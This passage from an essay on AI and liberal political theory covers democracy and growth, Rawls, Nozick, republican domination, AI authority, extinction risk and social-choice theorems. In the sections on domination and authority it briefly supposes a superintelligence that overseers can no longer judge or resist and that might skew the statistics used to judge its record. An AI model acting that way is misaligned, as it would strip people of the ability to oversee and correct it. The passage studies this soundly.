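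Landemore draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones. Suppose a government faces ten problems and the best expert can solve seven. Three such experts who think exactly alike will solve the same seven. Three people who can each solve only five may solve all ten between them if they have different strengths.

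The theorem has drawn severe criticism, including *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023). Much of the result comes from its assumptions. In the model, the best solvers turn out to be near copies of one another, and whenever the diverse group gets stuck, one of its members can find an improvement. If the experts had different blind spots and the other three people shared the same one, the experts would do better. Voters do share misconceptions, and they can fail to recognise a good answer when somebody offers it.

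A more modest claim remains, that outsiders help when they know something the experts don't. This is probably true of AI, because deciding what to build requires more than technical knowledge. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by its performance at "economically valuable work", which assumes that other work matters less. Engineers have no special authority on which kinds of work matter most.

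### The value of being able to change course

Democracy also lets people reverse a decision they come to regret. This matters most when they are unsure what they want and one of their options is permanent. Economists call the benefit of waiting to learn more before an irreversible choice "quasi-option value", a term from a 1974 paper on environmental damage by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher.

Suppose a country could put an AI system in permanent charge of allocating medical care. There is an 80% chance that citizens would endorse the system's priorities after living with them, in which case the country gains 10,000 years of healthy life every year. Otherwise it loses 10,000 every year. The country can commit now or first run a year-long trial whose only benefit is teaching people about the system.

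Committing is worth 6,000 years of healthy life annually on average (80% of 10,000 minus 20% of 10,000), so the trial costs 6,000. In return, citizens get a chance to reject a bad system. Waiting is better when

*T* · *q* · (1 − *p*) · *L* > *p* · *G* − (1 − *p*) · *L*

Here *p* is the probability that the system is good, *G* is the yearly gain if it is, and *L* is the yearly loss if it isn't. *T* is the number of years the decision lasts after the trial, and *q* is the probability that citizens will recognise a bad system and stop it. The left side is the value of keeping the choice open, and the right side is the value lost by delaying. If citizens are certain to recognise and stop a bad system, waiting is better whenever the decision lasts more than three years after the trial.

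| Years after the trial | Commit now | Wait, certain to catch a bad system | Wait, 20% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,000 | 16,000 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 66,000 | 80,000 | 64,000 |
| 30 | 186,000 | 240,000 | 192,000 |

Rights and democracy matter in the last column because the chance of catching a bad system depends on whether doctors can publish the results, patients can complain and voters can remove the officials in charge. Without these rights, a ten-year decision is not worth delaying, because people would probably learn too little from the trial or be unable to act on what they learned.

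The example supports reversible choices, and supports waiting only when no reversible version exists. If the country could adopt the system now and still switch it off after a year, it would gain 86,000 over the eleven years, more than under any option in that row of the table. Waiting also does permanent harm, because patients die during the trial, but the calculation already counts those deaths among the losses from delay.

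Uncertainty about values can justify caution even when the technology works. A system might do exactly what its designers asked and still impose priorities that the next generation rejects. In Bostrom's models, developers can learn how deadly superintelligence is, but not whether people want the world it would create.

### Does democracy make countries richer?

Mill claimed that free countries prosper more than others. His evidence was a handful of comparisons, such as one between Greek cities and Persian provinces, but prosperity may have helped make those places free. In the best-known modern test, *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only if several ratings agreed, which gave them 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals.

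Countries tend to become democratic just after a slump, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. The economists therefore used three other methods. First, they compared countries with similar recent economic histories, allowing for permanent differences between them, and found that GDP per capita (output per person) was about 20% higher 25 years after a transition than it would otherwise have been. Second, they gave more weight to non-democracies whose recent GDP made them look likely to democratise, and estimated a gain of 20–25%. Third, they used regional waves of democratisation, which can push a country towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economy, and estimated a gain of about 25%. A 20% gain over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The reasons for the gain were less clear, but democracies seemed to invest more, provide better schooling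 and health care, and have less unrest.

Later work has mostly reduced the estimate. *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019) corrected for a statistical bias and still found about 25%. But Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average of 10%. Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reduced the estimate most. They used the original data but dropped the assumptions that world economic trends affect all countries equally and that all economies adjust at the same speed. The estimated long-run effect fell from 21% to between 4% and 6%, and was too uncertain to rule out zero confidently.

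Some of the remaining benefit may also come from how democracies treat one another. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth*, democracy's effect on growth generally becomes insignificant or negative after accounting for the sanctions that democracies impose on other countries. Iwasaki's *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited* combined 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.02 to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

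The most direct challenge comes from *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025), which finds that democracy has slowed growth since 2001, perhaps because many democracies turned to populism and protectionism. A one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. Satellite measurements of night-time light gave a similar result, so false statistics from autocracies can't explain the finding. Life satisfaction also grew more slowly in democracies, though they did better on income inequality and carbon emissions.

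The effect may be smaller than Narita estimates. Narita puts the United States and China about three standard deviations apart, so the difference in their political systems would account for 6.6 points of growth a year. That is close to the whole gap between their growth rates, which leaves little of it to be explained by China starting much poorer. The method also relies on historical causes of democracy, such as how many European settlers died in a colony centuries ago, and these may have affected recent growth in other ways. Narita tested for this and the results held, but such tests can miss a flaw that the historical measures share.

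Studies of countries that lost democracy suggest the opposite. *Democracy in Decline* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2025) covers 169 countries between 1999 and 2023, a period that overlaps heavily with Narita's. Income per person was 4–6% lower two decades after a democracy collapsed. Most of the income loss came from the end of free and fair elections, and the loss of free expression mattered much less. This counts somewhat against Mill's emphasis on free discussion as a way to correct mistakes, although the benefits of free discussion may not show up in income.

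*The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) separated full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which mix elections with weak accountability, and found that hybrid regimes had about 20% lower GDP per capita than either democracies or full autocracies. On this evidence, a democracy that lets its institutions decay could lose a good deal of income, but an established autocracy may be no poorer than a democracy.

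Overall, democracy probably does not slow economic growth much and may raise it a little. That is enough for a utilitarian defence of democracy if democracy also makes governments treat people better. A loss of growth as large as the one Narita estimates would be a serious problem for that defence, because it would compound over decades into a huge difference in income.

### China's "AI-tocracy"

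Progress in AI may differ from growth in general. Economists long expected autocracies to be bad at advanced technology, because inventors fear that the ruler will seize what they create and rulers fear that inventions will undermine them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this on facial recognition in China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest with data on nearly three million government contracts and the software that facial-recognition companies registered.

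After local unrest, police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI. The researchers could not measure directly whether it reduced protest, so they compared how much unrest occurred in different places when the weather made protests more likely. There was less unrest where security agencies had already bought more of the technology. Purchases by other public bodies had no such effect, which suggests that police use made the difference.

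The companies benefited as well. Two years after a first contract with a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced 48.6% more software than expected. The increase included commercial products, and companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression thus funded AI development, which made repression more effective.

The study by Beraja and colleagues weakens one instrumental argument for democracy, that a government that wants advanced AI has to grant its people freedom first. Mill expected a despot's subjects to stagnate, but the Chinese AI companies in the study kept developing new products while their government suppressed protest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI or its AI industry mainly to repression. Most of the new software consisted of modest improvements, and they note that American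 military research also produced commercial technology, including the internet. In MIT News's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the study does not contradict the evidence that democracy helps growth.

### Thiel's claim that freedom and democracy conflict

The investor Peter Thiel rejects the link between freedom and democracy for a different reason. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." By freedom he meant mainly free markets and low taxes, which he thought voters would never support for long. He cited the government response to the 2008 financial crisis, and wrote that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. He later added that nobody should lose the vote, but that he had little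 hope that voting would make things better.

Thiel instead wanted to escape politics through technology. He hoped for new spaces for freedom on the internet, in outer space and in settlements at sea, and described a "deadly race between politics and technology" that a single inventor might decide.

Berlin observed that a democracy can suppress freedom, but Thiel claims that it reliably will. His evidence is a sketch of American history in which government kept growing. But for many decades of that history the United States was both a democracy and a largely market economy, so at most he shows that voters want less economic freedom than he does. A utilitarian would also ask whether people would live better without democratic control, and the growth studies give no clear reason to think so. Another difficulty, as the Chinese case shows, is that a government can use new technology to tighten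 its hold on people who might have hoped to escape it. Thiel did warn against assuming that technology guarantees freedom. But if one person's invention could determine everyone's future, other people would have good reason to want a say in it.

### When usefulness runs out

While nobody knows what advanced AI will do, concern for welfare gives strong reasons to protect a free press, fair elections and the ability to reverse decisions. These reasons hold even for someone who thinks rights have no value in themselves. But they depend on circumstances, and Mill made exceptions. He accepted temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used the power to remove obstacles to freedom. He also thought despotism suited peoples at an early stage of what he called civilisation, and wrote in *Considerations on Representative Government* that foreign rule was often of the greatest advantage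 to them. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India without its people's consent. Someone who saw AI as an emergency, or thought an AI system understood the public good better than voters do, could argue for exceptions in the same way.

Confidence also weakens the argument for keeping options open. If officials in the medical example were 99% sure of the system instead of 80%, the trial would be worthwhile only for a decision lasting more than 98 years. Officials who were wrongly certain would reach the same conclusion, even though they most need a check on their decisions.

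If democracies grow faster because they educate people and keep them healthy, that economic advantage could also shrink once AI does most of the work. Health would still be part of welfare, but a government interested mainly in growth would have less reason to protect it.

Small minorities are especially at risk when rights are justified only by welfare, because a large enough benefit to everyone else can outweigh their losses. Suppose street cameras would prevent a hundred murders a year but lead police to imprison ten innocent members of a minority. A utilitarian can also count the fear the cameras cause and the risk that officials will abuse them, and may well conclude that the cameras do more harm than good. But the ten people's freedom would then depend on estimates of these harms and benefits.

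Mill argued against making exceptions because for every despot who reforms an abuse, ninety-nine only create them. A society may therefore do best to treat rights as firm rules, without recalculating in each case whether respecting them promotes welfare. That is a good reason to distrust rulers who claim to know better, but it also depends on their record, and a ruler with a reliable AI adviser might have a better one. People whose rights rest only on usefulness are in much the same position as the subjects of an indulgent despot, who, Mill wrote, could never forget that they held their liberty "on sufferance".

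## What do liberal theories forbid in the pursuit of progress?

Many liberals think governments and companies must respect some rights even when violating them would produce more welfare. These rights rule out some ways of advancing AI. Liberals disagree about which ways, partly because the freedoms that protect people from AI also protect those who want to build it.

### Rawls on liberty and saving

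The American philosopher John Rawls developed the most influential theory of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, talents, religion or generation. Anyone might turn out to belong to a persecuted minority, so he argued that nobody would risk their basic liberties for the chance of a higher income. They would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and protection from arbitrary arrest. They would then accept economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefited the worst off.

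In Rawls's theory, a government may not take away basic liberties to make people richer. Suppose AI companies promised to double the incomes of the poorest citizens if parliament suspended elections for ten years, so that no new government could change the rules. A utilitarian would have to work out whether the deal was worth it, but Rawls would refuse it however much incomes rose. He made an exception only for societies too poor for people to make real use of their freedoms.

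The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who don't know their own place in society, might reasonably give up some political liberties for a large material gain. AI makes his objection harder to dismiss, because the gain might be a cure for a fatal disease. Rawls compared liberty mainly with income and wealth, and it isn't obvious that someone who might turn out to be dying would value the right to vote above a cure.

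Rawls also denied that justice requires endless growth. He argued that people who didn't know which generation they belonged to would agree that each generation should save something for the next, including knowledge and skills as well as machines. But the purpose of saving is to make just institutions possible. Once these are secure, the duty to accumulate more ends, though citizens may still choose to grow richer. Rawls thought a just society did not need great wealth, and that beyond some point wealth was more likely to hinder it.

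Pursuing some AI progress could still be a duty. Many countries are too poor to maintain good courts and schools, and faster growth there might serve the purpose Rawls had in mind. Norman Daniels, who extended Rawls's theory to medicine, argued that society owes people health care because illness deprives them of a fair chance in life. On that view, patients in a rich country might also have a claim to faster medical research, though not if it would violate anyone's basic liberties.

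### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick replied to Rawls with *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which made the term "side constraint" familiar. He distinguished a constraint against violating rights from the goal of minimizing rights violations. If a mob will kill several people unless a sheriff frames an innocent man, framing him would serve the goal, but the constraint forbids it. Nozick argued that society consists only of individual people with their own lives, so there is no larger being whose gain makes up for the victim's loss. On this view, a laboratory may not test an AI-designed drug on prisoners against their will, however many patients would benefit.

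The same constraints protect inventors. Nozick imagined a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug from chemicals that remain available to others and will sell it only on his terms. Nozick thought this researcher wrongs nobody, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a powerful model with its own money may keep it or sell it as it likes, and the state may not seize it or redistribute the profits.

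Real AI companies may have a weaker claim than Nozick's researcher. Nozick required people to acquire property justly and to correct past injustices. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that developers trained image generators on the work of artists who now have to compete with those generators. If copying that work without permission wronged the artists, Nozick's theory gives them a claim against the companies.

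Nozick also found it hard to apply constraints to risk. If any chance of harming someone violated that person's rights, nobody could drive a car. He suggested that a community may forbid a dangerous activity if it compensates the people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving and has to pay for taxis. Under this principle, a government that halted frontier AI might owe developers compensation, although Nozick was thinking of ordinary activities that people need for a normal life. He left open whether a constraint still holds when breaking it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

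### The freedom to innovate

The liberal case for letting AI advance includes freedom of inquiry as well as property. Mill's warning about silencing opinions applies to research too, since an official who forbids a line of work cannot know what it would have revealed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over American export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A law that required a licence to publish AI code would have to overcome that protection, though the court accepted that the government may consider what the code can do.

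The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about enterprise in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). Nobody can tell in advance who will make the next valuable discovery, so a freedom that only one person in a million uses may matter more to everyone else than the freedoms they use themselves. A licensing board can approve only the uses its members can imagine. Wider access to AI can also help people who have little power now. Lazar notes that language models might assist those who cannot afford professional expertise, and he considers more power to do harmless things plainly good.

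Liberals also have reason to distrust the officials who would restrict AI. An agency that licenses AI has to detect unlicensed AI, so it needs to know who owns powerful chips and what they run on them. Officials could use that knowledge against critics, or favour companies that help them. If the rules exempted the army and police, a pause would leave the most capable AI with the institutions best able to coerce the public.

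These arguments are strongest for research, publication and everyday uses of AI. Mill defended free trade because free markets usually work better, not on grounds of personal liberty. He wrote in *On Liberty* that "trade is a social act", which affects other people and so falls within society's authority. Rawls left the right to own factories and businesses off his list of basic liberties. John Tomasi argued in *Free Market Fairness* (2012) that this was a mistake, because running a business can matter as much to someone's life as practising a religion. But even religious freedom doesn't allow people to endanger their neighbours, so the freedom to innovate is not enough to justify a company doing something that might kill people who have nothing to do with its product.

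### Power that its holder uses kindly

A company could respect everyone's rights and still have enormous power over them. Philosophical republicans, who are unrelated to the American party, define freedom as the absence of domination, so they object to such power even if its holder never abuses it. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other could make. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while his master remains well disposed towards him, so he takes care to please his master.

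In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies this idea to AI. In a minor example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that advertisements on his other devices will spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour because of an algorithm he can't control, even though nobody has interfered with him. In a more serious example, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton grants that this may have been reasonable, but he objects that a company decided who could stand in an election and voters had no way to hold it to account.

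Hamilton argues that people could escape only in principle by not using these products, because most would have to nearly give up the internet, including for work, and they would still live under politicians whom other users had elected.

Hamilton doesn't want to stop AI development. Republican political theory can accept a great deal of interference if the people subject to it have enough control over it, as when someone with a drinking problem is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. He recommends that users be able to see why an algorithm recommends something and change its settings, and that citizens be able to challenge automated decisions. Because the companies operate across borders, he also wants international institutions that can hold them to account.

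AI might even reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, point out that an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and isn't swayed by hunger or a bad mood. A claimant might well rather have her case decided by a program that applies the published rules than by an official who dislikes her. But if the program simply carries out its owner's wishes, she is subject to the owner's will instead of the official's. Sparks and Jayaram therefore require that the people's representatives put such systems in place and that citizens can contest the results.

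Other liberals think the republican ideal is too demanding. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that nobody can remove every possibility of arbitrary interference, and that trying to would be undesirable. A state strong enough to restrain Google, for example, is also strong enough to oppress its citizens. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference and deal separately with the inequality between those who hold power and those who don't.

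This disagreement becomes important if AI far surpasses human abilities. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislators can keep a central bank in check because they can see whether it meets its inflation target and can change its mandate if it doesn't. The usual republican remedy for domination is this kind of institutional reform. But new rules don't restore the overseers' control if they can no longer judge or resist what an AI system does. A superintelligence in that position would dominate people even if it treated them perfectly. Someone who shares Lazar's view would instead ask how likely it was to mistreat them, which might be almost impossible to find out. Rost considers a single system, and acknowledges that several systems checking one another might reduce the problem.

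### Why good results do not confer a right to govern

Lazar's own account concerns what justifies power over others. He argues that AI systems already govern people, because they set and enforce rules about what people may do. A chatbot that refuses a request removes one of the user's options. Lazar observes that this limits the user's behaviour, though developers describe it as aligning the model with human values. Anthropic's first "constitution" for its model Claude combined principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service without ranking them, which left much of the interpretation to the model.

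Lazar asks whether such power serves good ends, whether its holders follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to govern at all. Most political philosophers call this right "legitimacy", but he calls it "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for proper procedure. During the Covid pandemic, health authorities wanted to use phones to help trace infections. A central database would have worked better with human contact tracers, but would have shown the authorities who had met whom. Apple and Google chose a decentralised system, which protected privacy but could not support the tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar thinks the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

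Proper procedure alone doesn't give an institution the authority to govern. Lazar finds that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, often reaches reasonable conclusions by impeccable procedures, but has its authority only because the company decided to create it. In his view, the governed community must grant the authority to govern through democratic procedures. He adds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that people who authorise power must be able to tell whether its holders are using it properly, so AI that governs has to be explainable.

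Lazar accepts that in a grave and urgent emergency, a system may do enough good to outweigh these objections, as a utilitarian might argue. Outside emergencies, a society can usually answer the objections without undue sacrifice by giving people a say and a way to appeal, so it doesn't need to outweigh them. He doesn't propose outlawing the technology, because people gain too much from it and some of its power protects users from one another. Meta, for example, made unwanted touching impossible in its virtual world by putting a four-foot boundary around each person's figure. On this account, liberals should care more about who controls an AI system, and under what rules, than about how capable it is.

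Philosophers disagree about whether expertise could ever confer authority. David Estlund calls the step from "knows best" to "should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2016, when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, but did not let the program determine a sentence. Part of the problem was that the developer kept the program's workings secret, which disclosure would have solved. Rost distinguishes such secrecy from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. That reasoning would fail Rawls's requirement that those in power justify fundamental political decisions with reasons all reasonable citizens could accept.

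Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, set a less demanding standard. He held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Patients follow a doctor's advice on this basis without understanding the biochemistry, so people could follow a very capable AI with a good record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but notes that people must still be able to judge the record for themselves. A superintelligence might influence the statistics they would use to judge it.

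### Exposing everyone to a risk of death

The ability to put people in danger is a form of power over them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver, because they put eight billion people at risk without knowing the odds or asking for consent.

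The comparison understates what AI might offer, because five minutes are worth almost nothing while Bostrom's heart patient dies without the operation. A closer comparison might be a taxi in which one passenger is having a heart attack. A 1% risk could be worth taking for that passenger, but the others would be risking their lives for someone else's benefit, and the driver would still have to ask the passengers' permission.

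The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström objects that developers release one model after another, and if each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses is always a sound way to decide. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

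T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to judge such risks without adding up everyone's gains and losses. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection wins. It would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because no single person's discomfort compares with his death.

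Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains the dispute with a case about air travel. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Some contractualists judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view air travel is permissible, because each person on the ground faces only a tiny risk, while travellers would lose a great deal if nobody could fly. Others judge a policy by its outcomes. On this view air travel is wrong, because about ten people will be severely injured, and such an injury is far worse than losing the chance to fly. Judging by outcomes seems much too strict, since it would also forbid many other everyday activities.

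The outcome test may be less strict about the risk of extinction than about everyday risks. Endörfer applies the test's full force only to harm that at least one person is nearly certain to suffer. Air travel will almost certainly hurt someone, but an AI system with a 2% chance of killing everyone will most likely kill nobody. The test could therefore forbid self-driving cars, which will eventually kill someone, more readily than a small risk of extinction. This result suggests that his account, which concerns routine activities, can't simply be applied to a catastrophe that would strike everyone at once.

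Judging by prospects can also let one person's objection decide the outcome for everyone. In the earlier example from Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence now carried a 10% risk, which two years of safety work would cut to 5%. A healthy person who was almost certain to survive those two years would gain about 70 expected years of life from the delay. A patient certain to die before then would lose about 1,260 expected years. If the strongest individual objection wins, this patient could demand an immediate launch even if nobody else wanted one, although it would double the risk to everyone. A utilitarian, adding up everyone's gains and losses, might well decide to wait. Contractualists can resist this by saying that people have a stronger complaint against those who endanger them than against those who fail to save them, but then they are no longer comparing only prospects.

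The test by prospects has other difficulties. A lottery that picked one person in a million for a fatal medical experiment might improve everyone's chances of a long life, yet most people would consider it murder. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has implications contractualists could hardly accept, and that they should judge by outcomes instead. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, adds that people differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so whatever single threshold is chosen, some could reasonably reject it. If so, some could reasonably reject Aaronson's 2%.

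*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount people's complaints by the objective risk of harm rather than by how likely harm seems on the evidence. Physicists on the Manhattan Project could not entirely rule out that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, we now know that it couldn't have, so on the objective view nobody had a complaint about that danger. But the physicists didn't know this when they had to decide, and AI developers are in much the same position.

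Compensation makes many ordinary risks easier to justify. Endörfer argues that airlines should compensate an injured farmer for his actual injury. If they owed him only for the one-in-a-million risk he faced beforehand, he would get one dollar for losing an arm worth a million. AI companies could pay for wrongful arrests and crashes in the same way, but they couldn't compensate anyone for human extinction.

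### Consent and the cost of delay

The obvious liberal rule, that nobody should impose such a risk without consent, would let one person stop any project that affects everybody. Häggström accepts this objection, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, and concludes that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't suit large technologies. Giving everyone a veto would have blocked much of the progress that made people richer and healthier.

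A rule requiring everyone's agreement would forbid holding a system back as well as launching it, because patients who might have lived with an earlier cure have not consented to wait. Many liberals would answer that a company endangers people by releasing a dangerous system, but merely fails to help them by not building it. In Nozick's terms, nobody has a right to a drug that the researcher never made. This answer works well for a company that chooses to wait, but a government that orders a delay stops willing developers from helping willing patients. The order may still be justified, just as police may stop a driver who is rushing medicine to a hospital through a crowd.

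Human rights law can support such a restriction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI, even though the threat is uncertain. Curran shows in *Longtermism and aggregation* that the refusal to add up people's claims conflicts with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to benefits for people in the very far future. A liberal who won't let many small benefits outweigh one person's death therefore can't argue for caution by simply counting up trillions of possible descendants, and has to argue mainly from what extinction would do to each person it killed.

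Häggström concludes that developers need collective democratic consent rather than a veto for each person. Such consent seems especially important if the people taking the risk have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, claims that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism and that their moral views are far from representative of the public. But a majority can consent to things that wrong a minority. If 60% of voters accepted a 2% chance of extinction in the hope of much longer lives, the other 40% would face the same risk. Whether that wrongs them presumably depends on the size of the risk and the possible benefit, so liberals who reject a veto for each person still need a way to weigh welfare against rights.

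## Can one ethical theory give weight to both welfare and rights?

Most people care about both welfare and rights, so they need a method for deciding when the two conflict. Two theorems in economics appear to show that every such method has a serious flaw. Both involve the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better for society. The principle is hard to reject, because anyone who violates it gives everybody something they like less.

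### Sen's theorem

The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a little personal liberty. His best-known example is about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but a similar one works for AI. Suppose Ana and Ben win a free year with an AI companion, a program that chats like a friend, and only one of them can use it.

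Ana loves AI companions and thinks shy Ben would benefit from one even more than she would. She would most like Ben to use it, next like to use it herself, and least like it to go unused. Ben thinks AI companions are bad for people, especially for Ana, who gets attached easily. He would most like nobody to use it, but he would rather use it himself than let Ana have it.

Using the program is a private matter, so each of them should have the final say on their own use. That leads to three judgments:

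- Ana would rather use the program than leave it unused, so "Ana uses it" is better than "nobody uses it".
- Ben would rather leave it unused than use it himself, so "nobody uses it" is better than "Ben uses it".
- Both would rather Ben used it than Ana, so by the Pareto principle "Ben uses it" is better than "Ana uses it".

These judgments form a cycle. Whichever option society picks, another is better, so no option is acceptable.

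The two private choices in this example share an option, "nobody uses it", but the proof also works when they share none. Suppose Ana has the final say between *w* and *x*, and Ben between *y* and *z*. If Ana prefers *w* to *x*, Ben prefers *y* to *z*, and both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, then *w* beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *w*. If Ana and Ben both had the final say over the same pair, their decisions would conflict whenever they disagreed.

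The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the theorem's four assumptions. Society's method of ranking options must work whatever people prefer, produce no cycles, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. Changing the definition of freedom may not avoid the paradox. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that the republican idea of freedom as the absence of domination faces a version of it.

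### Four replies to Sen

Some economists drop the assumption that the method must handle every possible preference. The cycle would disappear if Ana and Ben stopped meddling in each other's lives and each cared only about their own use of the program. This solution works well for books and chatbots but less well for more powerful AI, because Ben has good reason to care whether his neighbour is using it to design a virus.

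Nozick replied to Sen that rights determine which options are open to people and do not rank outcomes. On this view, Ana may use the program, Ben may refuse it, and society has nothing more to decide. Ana ends up using it. There is no cycle because society does not rank the outcomes, but both would still have preferred Ben to use it instead.

Ana and Ben could avoid that loss if they were allowed to waive their rights. The legal scholar Howard Chang defends this solution in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). Ana could promise not to use the program if Ben promises to use it, and both would get an outcome they prefer. But someone might have to check that Ben keeps his promise, which would intrude on the private life his right was supposed to protect. The eight billion people exposed to a risky AI launch also can't bargain with one another as Ana and Ben can.

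Sen concluded that unanimous preference is not always decisive. Sometimes people agree only because some of them are mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, two AI companies might both prefer racing over an agreed delay because each thinks it has a 70% chance of coming first. They can't both be right, so their agreement is poor evidence that the race is a good idea.

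### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell kept the Pareto principle and used it to attack ideas of fairness. They defend welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters when judging a policy. Utilitarianism is one kind of welfarism, but a welfarist may also care how evenly welfare is spread. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they proved that anyone who gives independent weight to anything other than welfare must sometimes prefer a policy that makes everyone worse off.

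Suppose a welfare office can have either human officials or a computer program decide claims, and everyone would be equally well off either way. Someone who thinks human decisions are valuable in themselves will prefer the officials. If this person considers human decisions worth five units of welfare per person, they will prefer the officials even when the program would save enough money to make everyone better off by one unit.

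Giving human decisions a smaller weight doesn't help, because a smaller benefit from the program would produce the same result. The proof assumes that everyone wants more of some good, such as money, and that a tiny increase in it never causes a sudden jump in how good a policy is (economists call this continuity).

In this argument, people's welfare includes getting whatever they want. If claimants hate having a program judge them, they aren't equally well off under both systems, and a welfarist can prefer human officials for that reason. The theorem is a problem only for someone who would insist on human officials even if everyone affected preferred the program, all things considered.

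Chang replies that a theory can put the Pareto principle first and use fairness only when people's preferences conflict. The program decides if everyone prefers it, but the value of human decisions counts again if even one person would be worse off with the program. Fairness then never makes everyone worse off, because it matters only when it protects somebody.

However, a simple version of the rule that puts unanimity first produces another cycle. Suppose human officials would give two claimants 100 units of welfare each, program A would give both 101, and program B would give one 104 and the other 99. Program A beats the officials because both claimants prefer it. Program B beats program A because the claimants disagree and B's average is 101.5, compared with 101 for A. But the officials beat program B because the claimants disagree again and the five extra units raise the officials' score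 to 105.

Chang describes more complicated rules that always give a consistent ranking. They violate continuity and the condition that a ranking of two options should depend only on what people think of those two. He considers both conditions too strict for a moral theory, which seems reasonable if the alternative is to give up fairness altogether.

Critics including Chang later accepted that the theorem holds within a single society, but objected that, without further assumptions, it doesn't rule out using different standards for different societies. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed, but said this didn't matter for their purposes, because people who believe that a punishment should fit the crime want their own society to follow that principle.

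Welfarism has a serious problem of its own. Sen imagined two societies with the same people, each of whom has the same level of welfare in both. In one, the government taxes a rich person to help a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the rich one for pleasure. A welfarist has to call these societies equally good.

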